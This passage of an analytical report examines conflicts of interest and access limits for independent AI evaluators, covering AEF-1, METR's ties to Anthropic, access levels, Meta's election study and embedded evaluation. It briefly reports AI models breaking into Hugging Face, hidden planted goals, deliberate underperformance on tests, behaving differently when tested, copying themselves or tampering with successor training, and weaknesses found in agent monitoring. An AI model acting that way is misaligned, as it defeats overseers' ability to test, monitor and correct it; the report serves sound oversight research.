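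### Unconscious bias

Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman explained in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) how auditors can slant a report without meaning to, which they called moral seduction. In their account, auditors make many small judgements and seldom face one clear choice between honesty and corruption. Their interests affect which evidence they notice, how hard they question it and how they interpret it when it is ambiguous. Each step seems reasonable, so they sincerely believe the conclusion. Threats of punishment have little effect, because people cannot decide to stop a bias they don't know they have.

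The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described one way this happens. People ask whether they can believe a conclusion they like, but whether they must believe one they dislike. An evaluator might therefore recheck a friend's model when it fails a test but not when it passes. If a model should fail 20 of 100 safety tests and one result in ten is wrong, the first run will show about 26 failures, of which eight are false, and will miss two real ones. An evaluator who rechecks only the failures will report 18, and a hostile one who rechecks only the passes will report 28, even though every correction they make is valid.

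Experiments support this account. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave volunteers the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and paid them a bonus for guessing accurately what a judge would award. Volunteers told before reading it that they would argue for the injured rider guessed about $18,500 more than those told they would argue for the other side. When volunteers learned their role only after reading the file, the gap was about $7,000, so most of the bias came from how they read the evidence. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman later asked people to value a company while acting for its buyer or its seller. Their valuations favoured their own side even when the researchers asked for private estimates and paid for accuracy.

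Researchers had just assigned the volunteers in these experiments their roles, so the results cannot show how strongly an old friendship would affect a professional evaluator. Bias can influence an assessment more when methods are unsettled. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent and points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Evaluators of that risk therefore have to rely heavily on judgement.

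### AEF-1 and two evaluators' own policies

The field's main standard on such ties is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists AEF-1 among the standards its staff contributed to. Evaluators therefore helped write the rules for their own work, as many professions do.

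AEF-1 covers independence, access (what the developer lets an evaluator use) and transparency (what the public learns about the evaluation). METR has filled in the AEF-1 checklist for some of its reports. On independence, the developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially (section 2.2). Evaluators must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy (section 2.3) and disclose any potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation (section 2.4). The disclosure must include any shares that a competitor holds in the evaluator, and must state whether anyone working on the evaluation is also working for the developer or a direct competitor.

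Evaluators who own shares in a developer need to do more than disclose them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) endorses guidance from Stosz and colleagues (2025), apparently AEF-1, that people should not evaluate a company if they or an immediate family member hold direct equity in it.

AEF-1 leaves much to each evaluator's own policy. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a test from METR's policy, in which staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR commits to mitigating conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports.

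METR's test, which is based on how an outsider would react, is broad enough to cover a friendship, a former job or a shared office. Its weakness is that METR's own staff have to imagine that reaction, and people who underestimate their own bias will probably also underestimate how it looks to others. The US rule for accountants uses a similar test, based on a reasonable person, but a regulator or court can overrule the accountant.

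Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce holds no direct equity in AI developers. Staff must report potential conflicts of interest, and Transluce may respond by removing them from an evaluation or checking their work more closely. It always removes anyone who works for the developer, or who has a significant financial interest in it directly or through a spouse, partner or dependent. With each set of findings, it discloses whether it has received funding from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees.

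Transluce reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations, and that none came from the companies themselves. Transluce therefore received 38% of its revenue from people whose wealth may depend on two of the developers it evaluates, whereas METR refuses such donations.

The policy still leaves gaps. Transluce decides what counts as a "significant" financial interest. Its published percentages cover only donors who worked for a developer when they donated, which excludes former employees who kept their shares and investors who never worked there. Removal is automatic for someone who "works for" a developer, but not for someone who recently left.

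### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

In his December post, Bak-Coleman describes AEF-1 as full of loopholes and compares it with the rules of medical and scientific journals. He imagines an evaluator who co-founded an AI company with his sister. The evaluator gives her his shares, starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity, and evaluates her company while it offers him a lucrative job. Bak-Coleman claims that no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

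That may be true of the prompts, but section 2.4 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts. A job offer from the company under evaluation is obviously relevant, so the man would break the standard if he hid it, whatever he wrote on the checklist. Bak-Coleman's criticism is still useful, because people tend to answer only the questions on a form. An open question might work better. The checklist in *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for documenting AI evaluations, includes one about what relationships exist between the auditors and the organisation under evaluation, and how the auditors dealt with any conflicts.

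**Past and future jobs.** AEF-1's question about employment covers only people who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation. It misses someone who left recently, has just finished a consulting contract or is discussing a job. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
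- The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR. He then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his recent job.
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to the system card for its model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

None of these examples shows that anyone slanted a finding, and METR disclosed both of its own. It reported the job talks in the disclosures section of its report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them, and announced in 2025 that Cunningham had come from OpenAI. However, someone reading only the *Frontier Risk Report* and its checklist would not have known about his previous job. A look-back period would fix that with very little effort. The job talks are more serious because disclosing them did not remove the incentive.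 METR could have taken that person off the assessment until the talks ended.

**Competitors.** Section 2.2 of AEF-1 prohibits control by the developer being evaluated but not by its rivals. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator of Anthropic without breaking that section, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which will assess OpenAI from inside the company. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and Anthropic may since have sold its stake. But AEF-1 should also prohibit control by competitors, because a harsh report on OpenAI could benefit one of Goodfire's investors.

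**Relatives.** AEF-1 covers direct equity held by an evaluator's spouse, partner or dependent, but in the imaginary case the shares belong to the evaluator's sister. American auditing rules have the same limit for ordinary shareholdings, so the Forum has not been unusually lax, but they are stricter about jobs. An accountant is not independent if a parent, sibling or adult child holds a senior financial or executive post at the client. A similar rule in AEF-1 would disqualify the evaluator because of his sister's position, whoever owned the shares.

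**Future access.** Disclosure does little about an evaluator's fear of losing access, because every evaluator that needs a developer's permission has the same fear.

Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An evaluator may not know what its donors own, but it could ask anyone who supplied more than, say, 5% of its income to declare large holdings in AI developers.

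People involved in the Forum replied to Bak-Coleman's first post by directing him to AEF-1. He published his criticism of the standard on 3 December 2026, so they have had little time to answer it in detail. In his November post, he anticipated the defence that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and some former employees have sold their shares. He replied that the problem is the whole network of links between companies, donors and evaluators, including how it looks to the public. He asked how people would feel if BP and Shell had similar links with the groups that evaluated them. That comparison is a fair test of appearances, but it can't show which AI evaluations are wrong.

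### METR's ties to Anthropic

The most detailed charge against a single evaluator concerns METR's ties to Anthropic. In a September 2026 essay, Gyges judged METR's social ties by the rules that apply to accountants, and also traced financial and career connections. Many involve Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. The table separates what Gyges documents or reports as fact from what he or a reader might infer.

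| Reported tie | Possible inference |
|---|---|
| Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR works in Constellation, a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff | METR's staff will be reluctant to criticise their friends |
| METR accepts free tokens that would be worth millions of dollars | METR depends on Anthropic financially |
| Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off | METR still has obligations to Anthropic's investors |
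| METR received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, which Coefficient Giving had funded | The original donors meant the money for METR |
| Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Coefficient Giving whom METR's early work thanks, works at Anthropic and is married to its president | Anthropic has influence over METR through personal loyalty |

Gyges acknowledges that there is no proof of a tacit understanding behind the RAND grant, but writes that one probably existed. A RAND programme that funded frontier evaluations would have had few candidates, so METR could have won the grant without one. Gyges also accepts that METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving.

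METR advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI companies, whereas Gyges portrays its staff as earning "non-profit salaries" among better-paid friends. Competitive pay helps METR's independence by making a job at Anthropic less financially attractive, although developers can also offer shares.

METR's published work gives some evidence that it does not simply protect Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, an awkward finding for the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents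 and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change any conclusions. This is evidence against direct interference, but weaker evidence against unconscious bias, which would have affected the review before Anthropic saw a draft. METR's criticisms can't rule out bias either, because a less friendly evaluator might have been harsher.

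METR could test for bias by giving the same evidence to staff with close ties to Anthropic and to outside researchers without such ties, and having each group reach its conclusions separately. If the staff were consistently more lenient across many cases, that would suggest bias. A single disagreement would show little, since competent evaluators often interpret evidence differently.

METR has faced a similar question about OpenAI. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. Even if he did, the appointment could have been under discussion before then, though Curi gives no indication that it was. The marriage would be an obvious reason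 for the investigator to recuse themselves from any future investigation of OpenAI.

METR's documented ties are enough for it to fail an accountant's test of independence in appearance, at least for some of its staff. The claim that these ties have made METR's findings too favourable to Anthropic is unproven.

### Whether the field is too small for stricter rules

AI companies and safety officials told Curi that AI research has always been a small, close-knit community, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. An evaluator who has trained a frontier model knows which records to ask for and which explanations are implausible. A rule that kept such people out of evaluation would leave developers with even more of the expertise.

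This is a good argument against banning anyone who has ever worked for an AI company, but it is a less persuasive reason to accept every tie. Friendships with developers' staff may be unavoidable in a small field, but evaluators don't have to discuss jobs with a company while evaluating it. METR could also stop sharing premises by moving, though it might lose some useful conversations.

Most ties are to particular companies, so staff who are recused from evaluating one developer can still evaluate others. For example, an evaluator might have 30 staff, of whom eight have close ties to Anthropic and six to OpenAI, including two with ties to both. It could still assign 22 people to evaluate Anthropic and 24 to evaluate OpenAI. It would struggle only if the conflicted staff were the only ones who understood a particular kind of risk, or if it also excluded people with ties to a developer's competitors,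 which would leave 18 people for either company.

Medicine has a compromise for when experts are scarce. Bak-Coleman notes that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let an expert with a relevant commercial tie discuss a guideline but not vote on the recommendations affected by that tie. A former Anthropic engineer could likewise explain how the company's monitoring works and let colleagues judge whether it is adequate. The engineer might still influence them, but they would know about the tie and could question the explanation.

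The field could also recruit more widely. Security auditors, accident investigators and statisticians already have the skills to check access logs, interview staff and analyse samples. *Key Institutional Considerations* recommends that training programmes for evaluators teach professional ethics, as programmes in medicine, law and banking do.

### Comparing the remedies

Disclosure is the least burdensome remedy and the easiest to combine with others, but readers may not know how much to discount an opinion from someone with a conflict of interest. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar after hearing from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers whose pay depended on accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when people guessed high suggested about $20 if their conflict was secret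 and $24 if they had to disclose it. People discounted the disclosed advice somewhat, but they still guessed higher than those who didn't know about the conflict.

A published evaluation differs from this experiment because critics can examine its methods and the evaluator has a reputation to protect. Disclosure can also discourage conflicts. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein later found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. Evaluators should therefore disclose ties even when they also take stronger measures.

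Recusal works well for conflicts that affect one or two people, such as a spouse's job, but it cannot deal with one that affects the whole organisation, such as a tie through its offices or main donor. A manager with a conflict also has to stay out of decisions about the staff who replace them on the evaluation, or those staff may still worry about what the manager wants.

Divestment removes the financial incentive that comes from shares, and Anthropic already says its evaluators should hold no Anthropic shares. But a former employee of a private company may be unable to sell their shares, and would then need to stay out of evaluations of that company. Evaluators also should not satisfy the rule by giving their shares to relatives, as the evaluator in Bak-Coleman's story did.

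**Cooling-off periods** can stop people who have recently left a developer from evaluating it, or stop evaluation staff from joining a developer soon after assessing it. Under American law, an audit firm loses its independence from a client if a member of the audit team takes certain senior financial posts there without first waiting a year. A similar rule for AI evaluation would greatly weaken the incentive for staff to favour a developer they are discussing a job with. It would also make evaluation less attractive to talented people who expect to move between organisations, so evaluation organisations might have to pay them more. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods to protect developers' secrets, and a single contract clause could protect both secrets and independence.

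Using evaluators from different backgrounds is the best remedy for a shared outlook, because people cannot give up their beliefs the way they can sell shares. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by someone who worries about human extinction from AI, describes the "AI Safety" community as a social cluster in which METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute work on evaluations. Members of such a group may exaggerate a danger they all fear, or trust a developer whose staff fear it too. *Key Institutional Considerations* says researchers still need to work out how to gauge political and ideological conflicts. Excluding people with strong opinions would be a poor solution, since most knowledgeable evaluators have them.

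In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks developers to use several evaluation organisations and let them report how their conclusions differ. Anthropic already has three and has begun discussions with others, including Hugging Face. METR's social ties and Accenture's commercial ones would probably cause different mistakes, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence than agreement between nonprofits that shared donors and friends. If METR and Accenture disagreed, taking a middle position would not remove either bias, and readers would need to see the reasoning behind both conclusions.

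## Access to the system, its records and the people it affects

An evaluator with no financial or social ties to a developer may still need the developer's permission to do its work. Only the developer can supply an unreleased model, a version without safety filters or the records of its own tests. Without this access, the evaluator may miss serious faults, but a developer that dislikes what the evaluator publishes can withdraw the access.

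Suppose an outsider using only the public version of a system finds 40% of its serious faults and publishes them all. An invited evaluator with better access finds 80% and reports them all to the developer, but publishes only half for fear of losing that access. The public learns of the same number of faults from each. The invited evaluator may still prevent more harm, because the developer can fix every fault it hears about, but readers of the published report will wrongly assume that a thorough examination found nothing else. Better access therefore helps the public most when the developer cannot withdraw it after an unwelcome finding, for instance because a law or fixed-term contract guarantees it.

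### Three levels of access to a model

AEF-1 requires "sufficient" technical access, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Neither specifies exactly what access an evaluator needs or when. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They believe these levels match the Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative", but the Code itself does not make this match.

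At Access Level 1 (AL1), an evaluator has black-box access, so it can send prompts to the model and read the answers. It can also query a version without safety training, read the raw chain of thought and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. By these definitions, METR had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol.

A single success in a black-box test is enough to prove that a model can do something dangerous, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it cannot. As in Kaur's example of the 520 prompts, a test can easily miss an answer that the model rarely gives. The evaluator may also not think of a cleverer prompt that might produce that answer every time.

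AL2 adds grey-box access, which includes log-probabilities that show how likely the model is to choose each possible next word. With these, an evaluator who knows the wording of a harmful answer can calculate its probability without waiting for the model to produce it. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on new data. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still contain the knowledge, and fine-tuning can remove the refusal and reveal what an attacker could get from the model.

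AL3 adds white-box access, so the evaluator can read and alter the model's internal states. This lets the evaluator search for behaviour that its prompts have not triggered, or for signs that the model is deliberately doing badly on a test. The evaluator also receives the developer's full test reports, so it can check the developer's claims as well as the model.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | What an evaluator can establish |
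|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, including to versions without safety training | Topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, a description of its safeguards, and statements about internal test results | At least 20 business days | That some dangerous abilities or obvious weaknesses exist |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the responses of safety filters | AL1 plus detailed test methods and non-public settings | At least 20 business days | A better estimate of the model's greatest abilities, and how well its safeguards resist attack |
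| AL3 | AL2 plus internal states and full access to the filters | AL2 plus full test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Whether the model has hidden behaviours, and whether the developer's reported results hold up |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation. They think developers could offer AL2 now.

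Developers have often given evaluators less time than even AL1 requires. Outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, half the Code's figure. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests, but they usually can't design new ones or repair those that fail. They also have little time to read any extra documents they receive.

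As of January 2026, Charnock's team had found no outside evaluator with white-box access to a model that its developer keeps private. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give some evaluators access similar to an employee's. Most of the evidence that white-box access reveals more comes from models that anyone can download.

### The search for a planted objective

In a 2025 experiment on how much access matters, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked auditors to find it. The team that could only query the model failed. According to Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, auditors succeeded only when they had the model's training data and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

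One team's failure cannot show how often black-box audits miss hidden goals, since a more skilful or luckier team might have succeeded. But these auditors knew there was something to find, and an evaluator of a commercial model would not. The experiment is therefore a good reason to doubt a black-box report that a model has no hidden goals, but not to doubt a report that the model helped a tester write malicious code.

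Evaluators can get some of this access without asking the developer. Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (July 2025) listed DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI as having published the weights of their frontier models. Anyone with enough computing power can download such a model and examine its internal workings, and the developer cannot take the copy back. But published weights do not include the training data or any record of how people use the model.

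### Records and people outside the model

Even AL3 would not tell an evaluator whether the supermarket treated its job applicants fairly, because the three levels cover tests for dangerous capabilities. To investigate harm that depends on the social setting, an evaluator also needs evidence that the vendor of the CV-scoring software may not have:

- **Deployment settings.** The evaluator needs the cut-off score and a dated record of every change to it and to the model. Otherwise it may test a version that nobody was using when the harm occurred.
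- **Usage records.** These can show what happened to each application, including whether anyone opened a rejected CV. A manager may sincerely say that staff check low scores when the records show that they stopped months ago.
- **Complaints.** These can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. But few complaints may only mean that people don't know what happened. The supermarket could therefore receive fewer complaints per rejection than the hospital while treating applicants worse.
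- **Contact with people.** Managers can explain why they discard some high-scoring CVs, and applicants can explain what the software misunderstood.

The evaluator should also choose which records and people to examine. Suppose managers at 40 of the chain's 200 stores routinely discard CVs with career gaps. A random sample of ten stores has about a 90% chance of including at least one of the 40. If head office chooses the ten stores, it can leave out all of the 40, and the evaluator's report may then describe the ten stores accurately but miss the discarded CVs.

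Researchers can also combine records with what people say about themselves. In a study of the 2020 US election, Facebook (2020) planned to link survey answers to data on how consenting users behaved on its platforms, and to ask some of them to install an app that recorded what else they read and watched online. The researchers needed the surveys to find out whether what people saw changed their opinions.

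### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies often have good reasons to be cautious about access. King and Persily (2019), in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships*, list privacy, trade secrets and political sensitivity among the reasons academics often cannot use company data. Withholding data can protect users' privacy and legitimate investments in trade secrets, but withholding it because it is politically sensitive protects only the company.

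An evaluator with access to a model's log-probabilities may be able to work out details of its design. An evaluator who assesses several developers could carry knowledge from one to another, even by accident, and a leaked method of getting past a safeguard would help attackers. To reduce these risks, a developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators analyse the model through a controlled interface. Charnock and colleagues also recommend practices from other industries, such as supervised reading rooms, accounts that expire and logs of every file an evaluator opens. These measures take staff time, but the cost is small compared with that of building a frontier model.

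Non-disclosure agreements protect a developer's secrets, but a broad one can prevent an evaluator from reporting publicly on a fault it finds. A narrower agreement could list the kinds of detail the evaluator must keep secret and guarantee its right to publish its conclusions.

Protecting the people in the records is harder, because removing their names may not be enough. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, warn that someone could identify social media users through simple search queries. One solution is to let researchers analyse sensitive data only inside a secure system. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, a paper from the 2020 election study, describes an archive at the University of Michigan that works this way. Its staff vet applicants, who must be studying elections or checking the original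 findings. EU law requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers access to data.

An evaluator of the supermarket could similarly use records that replace applicants' names with codes. A separate organisation could hold the list of names and ask a random sample of applicants whether they would agree to an interview.

Someone other than the company should settle disputes over whether privacy justifies withholding records. Otherwise, the company can use privacy as an excuse to withhold embarrassing records, and an outsider who cannot see them cannot tell whether the privacy concern is real.

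### Meta and the 2020 US election

The election study is an unusually well-documented example of research that depended on a company's permission. Facebook, now Meta, worked with 17 outside academics to study how its platforms affected political attitudes. Two of them, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, chose the other 15.

Facebook promised several safeguards. The academics would take no money from the company, which could review their papers to remove confidential or personal information but could not reject them. Both sides would register their hypotheses and methods in advance, so that nobody could quietly drop an unwelcome result. Facebook also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe the project and publish his own account.

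The first four papers appeared in July 2023. One tested whether people become more extreme when they see mostly posts from those who share their politics. For three months, the researchers reduced such posts from about 54% to 36% of what one group saw on Facebook and left another group's feed unchanged. More than 23,000 people answered at least one survey after the election. The change had no measurable effect on their political attitudes, although three months during an election may be too short to undo the effects of years of social media use.

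Wagner observed more than 500 hours of meetings. He concluded that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for others because the academics had "independence by permission". He explained what that meant in practice in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

The academics controlled the design of the studies and the interpretation of the results, but they never held raw data on individual users. To get it, they would have had to become temporary employees of Meta, which they refused to do. Instead, they checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen.

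Meta could refuse a request on legal or privacy grounds. It also would not let the academics design new features that might reduce polarisation, so they could test only changes such as reordering posts.

One team asked Meta for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta refused. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. A catalogue of the data Meta held would have made the academics less dependent on asking the right question.

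**Order of publication.** Meta's researchers recommended finishing the papers on the experiments first. They thought these papers were the least likely to find large effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse, so the advice was reasonable even though it suited Meta.

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) described the academics as having "full operational and intellectual independence". Wagner's account supports the claim of intellectual independence much better than that of operational independence. Both he and *Science* thought that Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, had exaggerated what the papers showed about polarisation. The academics could not stop Meta from publicising its own interpretation, though they persuaded it to wait until the papers were out.

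### The dispute over changes to the feed

Another of the four papers compared Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm ranks, with one that showed the newest posts first. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the usual feed, which seemed to suggest that the algorithm protected people from misinformation.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the usual feed was different during the experiment because Meta had made 63 emergency changes, known as "break-glass" measures, to limit false claims about voter fraud. Using another Meta dataset, they estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around this time. The experiment may therefore have compared the newest-first feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less news from untrustworthy sources than usual.

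The usual feed had about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the newest-first feed. If the emergency changes reduced the usual feed's number by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76). The usual feed would still have had fewer untrustworthy posts than the newest-first feed, but the difference would have been 22% instead of the 41% the paper suggested. This estimate is rough, and the true correction is probably smaller because the drop began nearly six weeks into a three-month experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

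*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the researchers stood by their methods and results. They replied that they had always presented the findings as more nuanced than Meta did, and their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This is a fair defence of what they measured, but it doesn't establish how the feed behaves in ordinary times, which is what most readers wanted to know.

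Nobody outside Meta can easily settle the question, because the dates and effects of most of the changes are still secret. A leaked congressional memo, which Jackson helped to write, describes 12 of the 63 changes. It shows that on 30 November, more than three weeks before the experiment finished, Meta ended one measure that demoted posts about voter fraud. The feed used for comparison therefore changed more than once.

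There is no evidence that Meta made the changes to influence the study, but a company could make such changes to look good. The researchers were bound by the methods they had registered in advance, but Meta did not have to register changes to its algorithm. A company that agrees to an evaluation should therefore leave the system unchanged during the evaluation or give the evaluator a dated log of every significant change. Bagchi and colleagues could check the result only because Meta had shared the other dataset, and by then Meta had not updated that dataset since 2022.

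### Research without permission

Some researchers avoid these negotiations by testing the public product. They may still break its terms of service, which often prohibit attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarised a review which found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Researchers could apply to a company's access programme and perhaps get no reply, or go ahead without it and risk losing their accounts. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* adds that researchers often had no formal way to appeal against a suspension.

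Losing an account is a particular problem in research on AI because many AI systems require one, whereas a journalist can usually read a company's public website without the company's consent. Social media companies have also closed researchers' accounts. *The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health* reports that in 2021 Facebook removed the accounts of misinformation researchers who were automatically collecting its political advertisements without authorisation.

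*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming (2024)* proposes that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, they would not sue researchers who work in good faith and follow the rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, they would not suspend those researchers' accounts. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is little help if an automated system closes their account during a test. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

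Criminals could exploit a safe harbour by pretending to be researchers, since a developer cannot always tell from a prompt whether someone wants to test a safeguard or defeat it. The proposal partly addresses this by letting outside bodies approve researchers' accounts, which would also stop developers from favouring friendly researchers. A safe harbour can also exclude harmful conduct. Under model wording from HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, good faith may not cover people who demand payment for their findings, take sensitive data or copy the system to build a rival.

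HackerOne's wording protects researchers only from the company that adopts it. If the CV vendor had built its software on another developer's model, a researcher might need separate promises from the vendor, the model's developer and the supermarket. Legislation could cover all three. Brookings' *6 principles for independent research in a digital world*, which Tucker co-wrote, says universities and academic journals should protect researchers from legal risk.

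Developers now offer outsiders more ways to help assess their systems, but mostly on terms the developers set. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". CyberScoop reports that OpenAI chooses the members of its network of outside testers and commissions their work, and that some take part for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic has a policy that defines good-faith security research. Both companies also run programmes that give researchers access to their models. Adan and colleagues report that, as of December 2025, researchers had to reapply for each project and neither company had public rules on what researchers could publish.

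A full safe harbour would let people test a developer's products without being chosen by the developer. It would not give them better access than other customers have, so they would still be unlikely to find a well-hidden objective.

### Who cannot evaluate at all

Many people who could contribute to an evaluation lack the money, computing power or authority to run one. Adan and colleagues distinguish control over an evaluation's design, such as its definitions of harm and its scoring, from control over the computing, data, funding and model access it needs. An evaluator can have one without the other. For example, African researchers designed Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages, but they tested OpenAI's models using free credits from OpenAI, which could have ended the work by withdrawing them. Several of Uhura's authors also worked at OpenAI.

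Only two of the twelve African projects in the study controlled both the design and the resources, and only those two reached a high level of independence. Neither was very expensive. Sunbird, a Ugandan organisation that tested speech recognition, used about 20 hours of high-end processor time, which a foundation paid for. The South African team behind SAfriSenti, a collection of social media posts for testing how well models recognise sentiment, used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Testing the most advanced AI agents costs far more, as the value of the free tokens METR received suggests. None of the projects that tested models documented access to an unreleased model, so their findings came too late to affect release decisions.

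Money and hardware are not always the main obstacle. Researchers in Barcelona needed only one ordinary graphics card to study AI that interprets fetal ultrasound scans. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans, and ten of their staff and colleagues became co-authors, but the design and analysis took place in Spain. Adan's team attributes this to a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority at the African sites.

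Richer countries can also have little control. In three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the analysis tools. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. This matters for the quality of the results as well as for fairness. In the July 2025 exercise, the automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. They were usually least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, but no Indian institute took part and Kenya did not control the scoring.

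These findings come from public documents, which may omit some of the participants' work, and Canada and Kenya may have preferred the roles they had. The link between resources and independence is also partly definitional, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Even so, a Kenyan evaluator who suspects that a scorer interprets Kiswahili incorrectly can do little about it without access to the scorer and the model.

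Adan's team recommends that each participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one set of tests, including the scoring. The team also recommends that participants be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools they helped build. For work outside such exercises, it asks developers and cloud companies to grant renewable access that lasts several years.

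## Evaluators working inside the developer

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, often in its offices and on its equipment, but answers to another organisation. Embedding is meant to give outsiders an employee's view of a company without making them its employees. The academics in the 2020 election project refused to become temporary employees of Meta, which limited what they could see. When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it said embedded evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk directly to staff.

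Until recently, outside evaluators often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this can miss serious risks. A company may use a model internally long before release, when the model could run unauthorised copies of itself or tamper with its successor's training. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Apollo adds that final tests could not have caught the problem that led OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The point about timing is sound, though Apollo had something to gain from the argument, as it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published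 this.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

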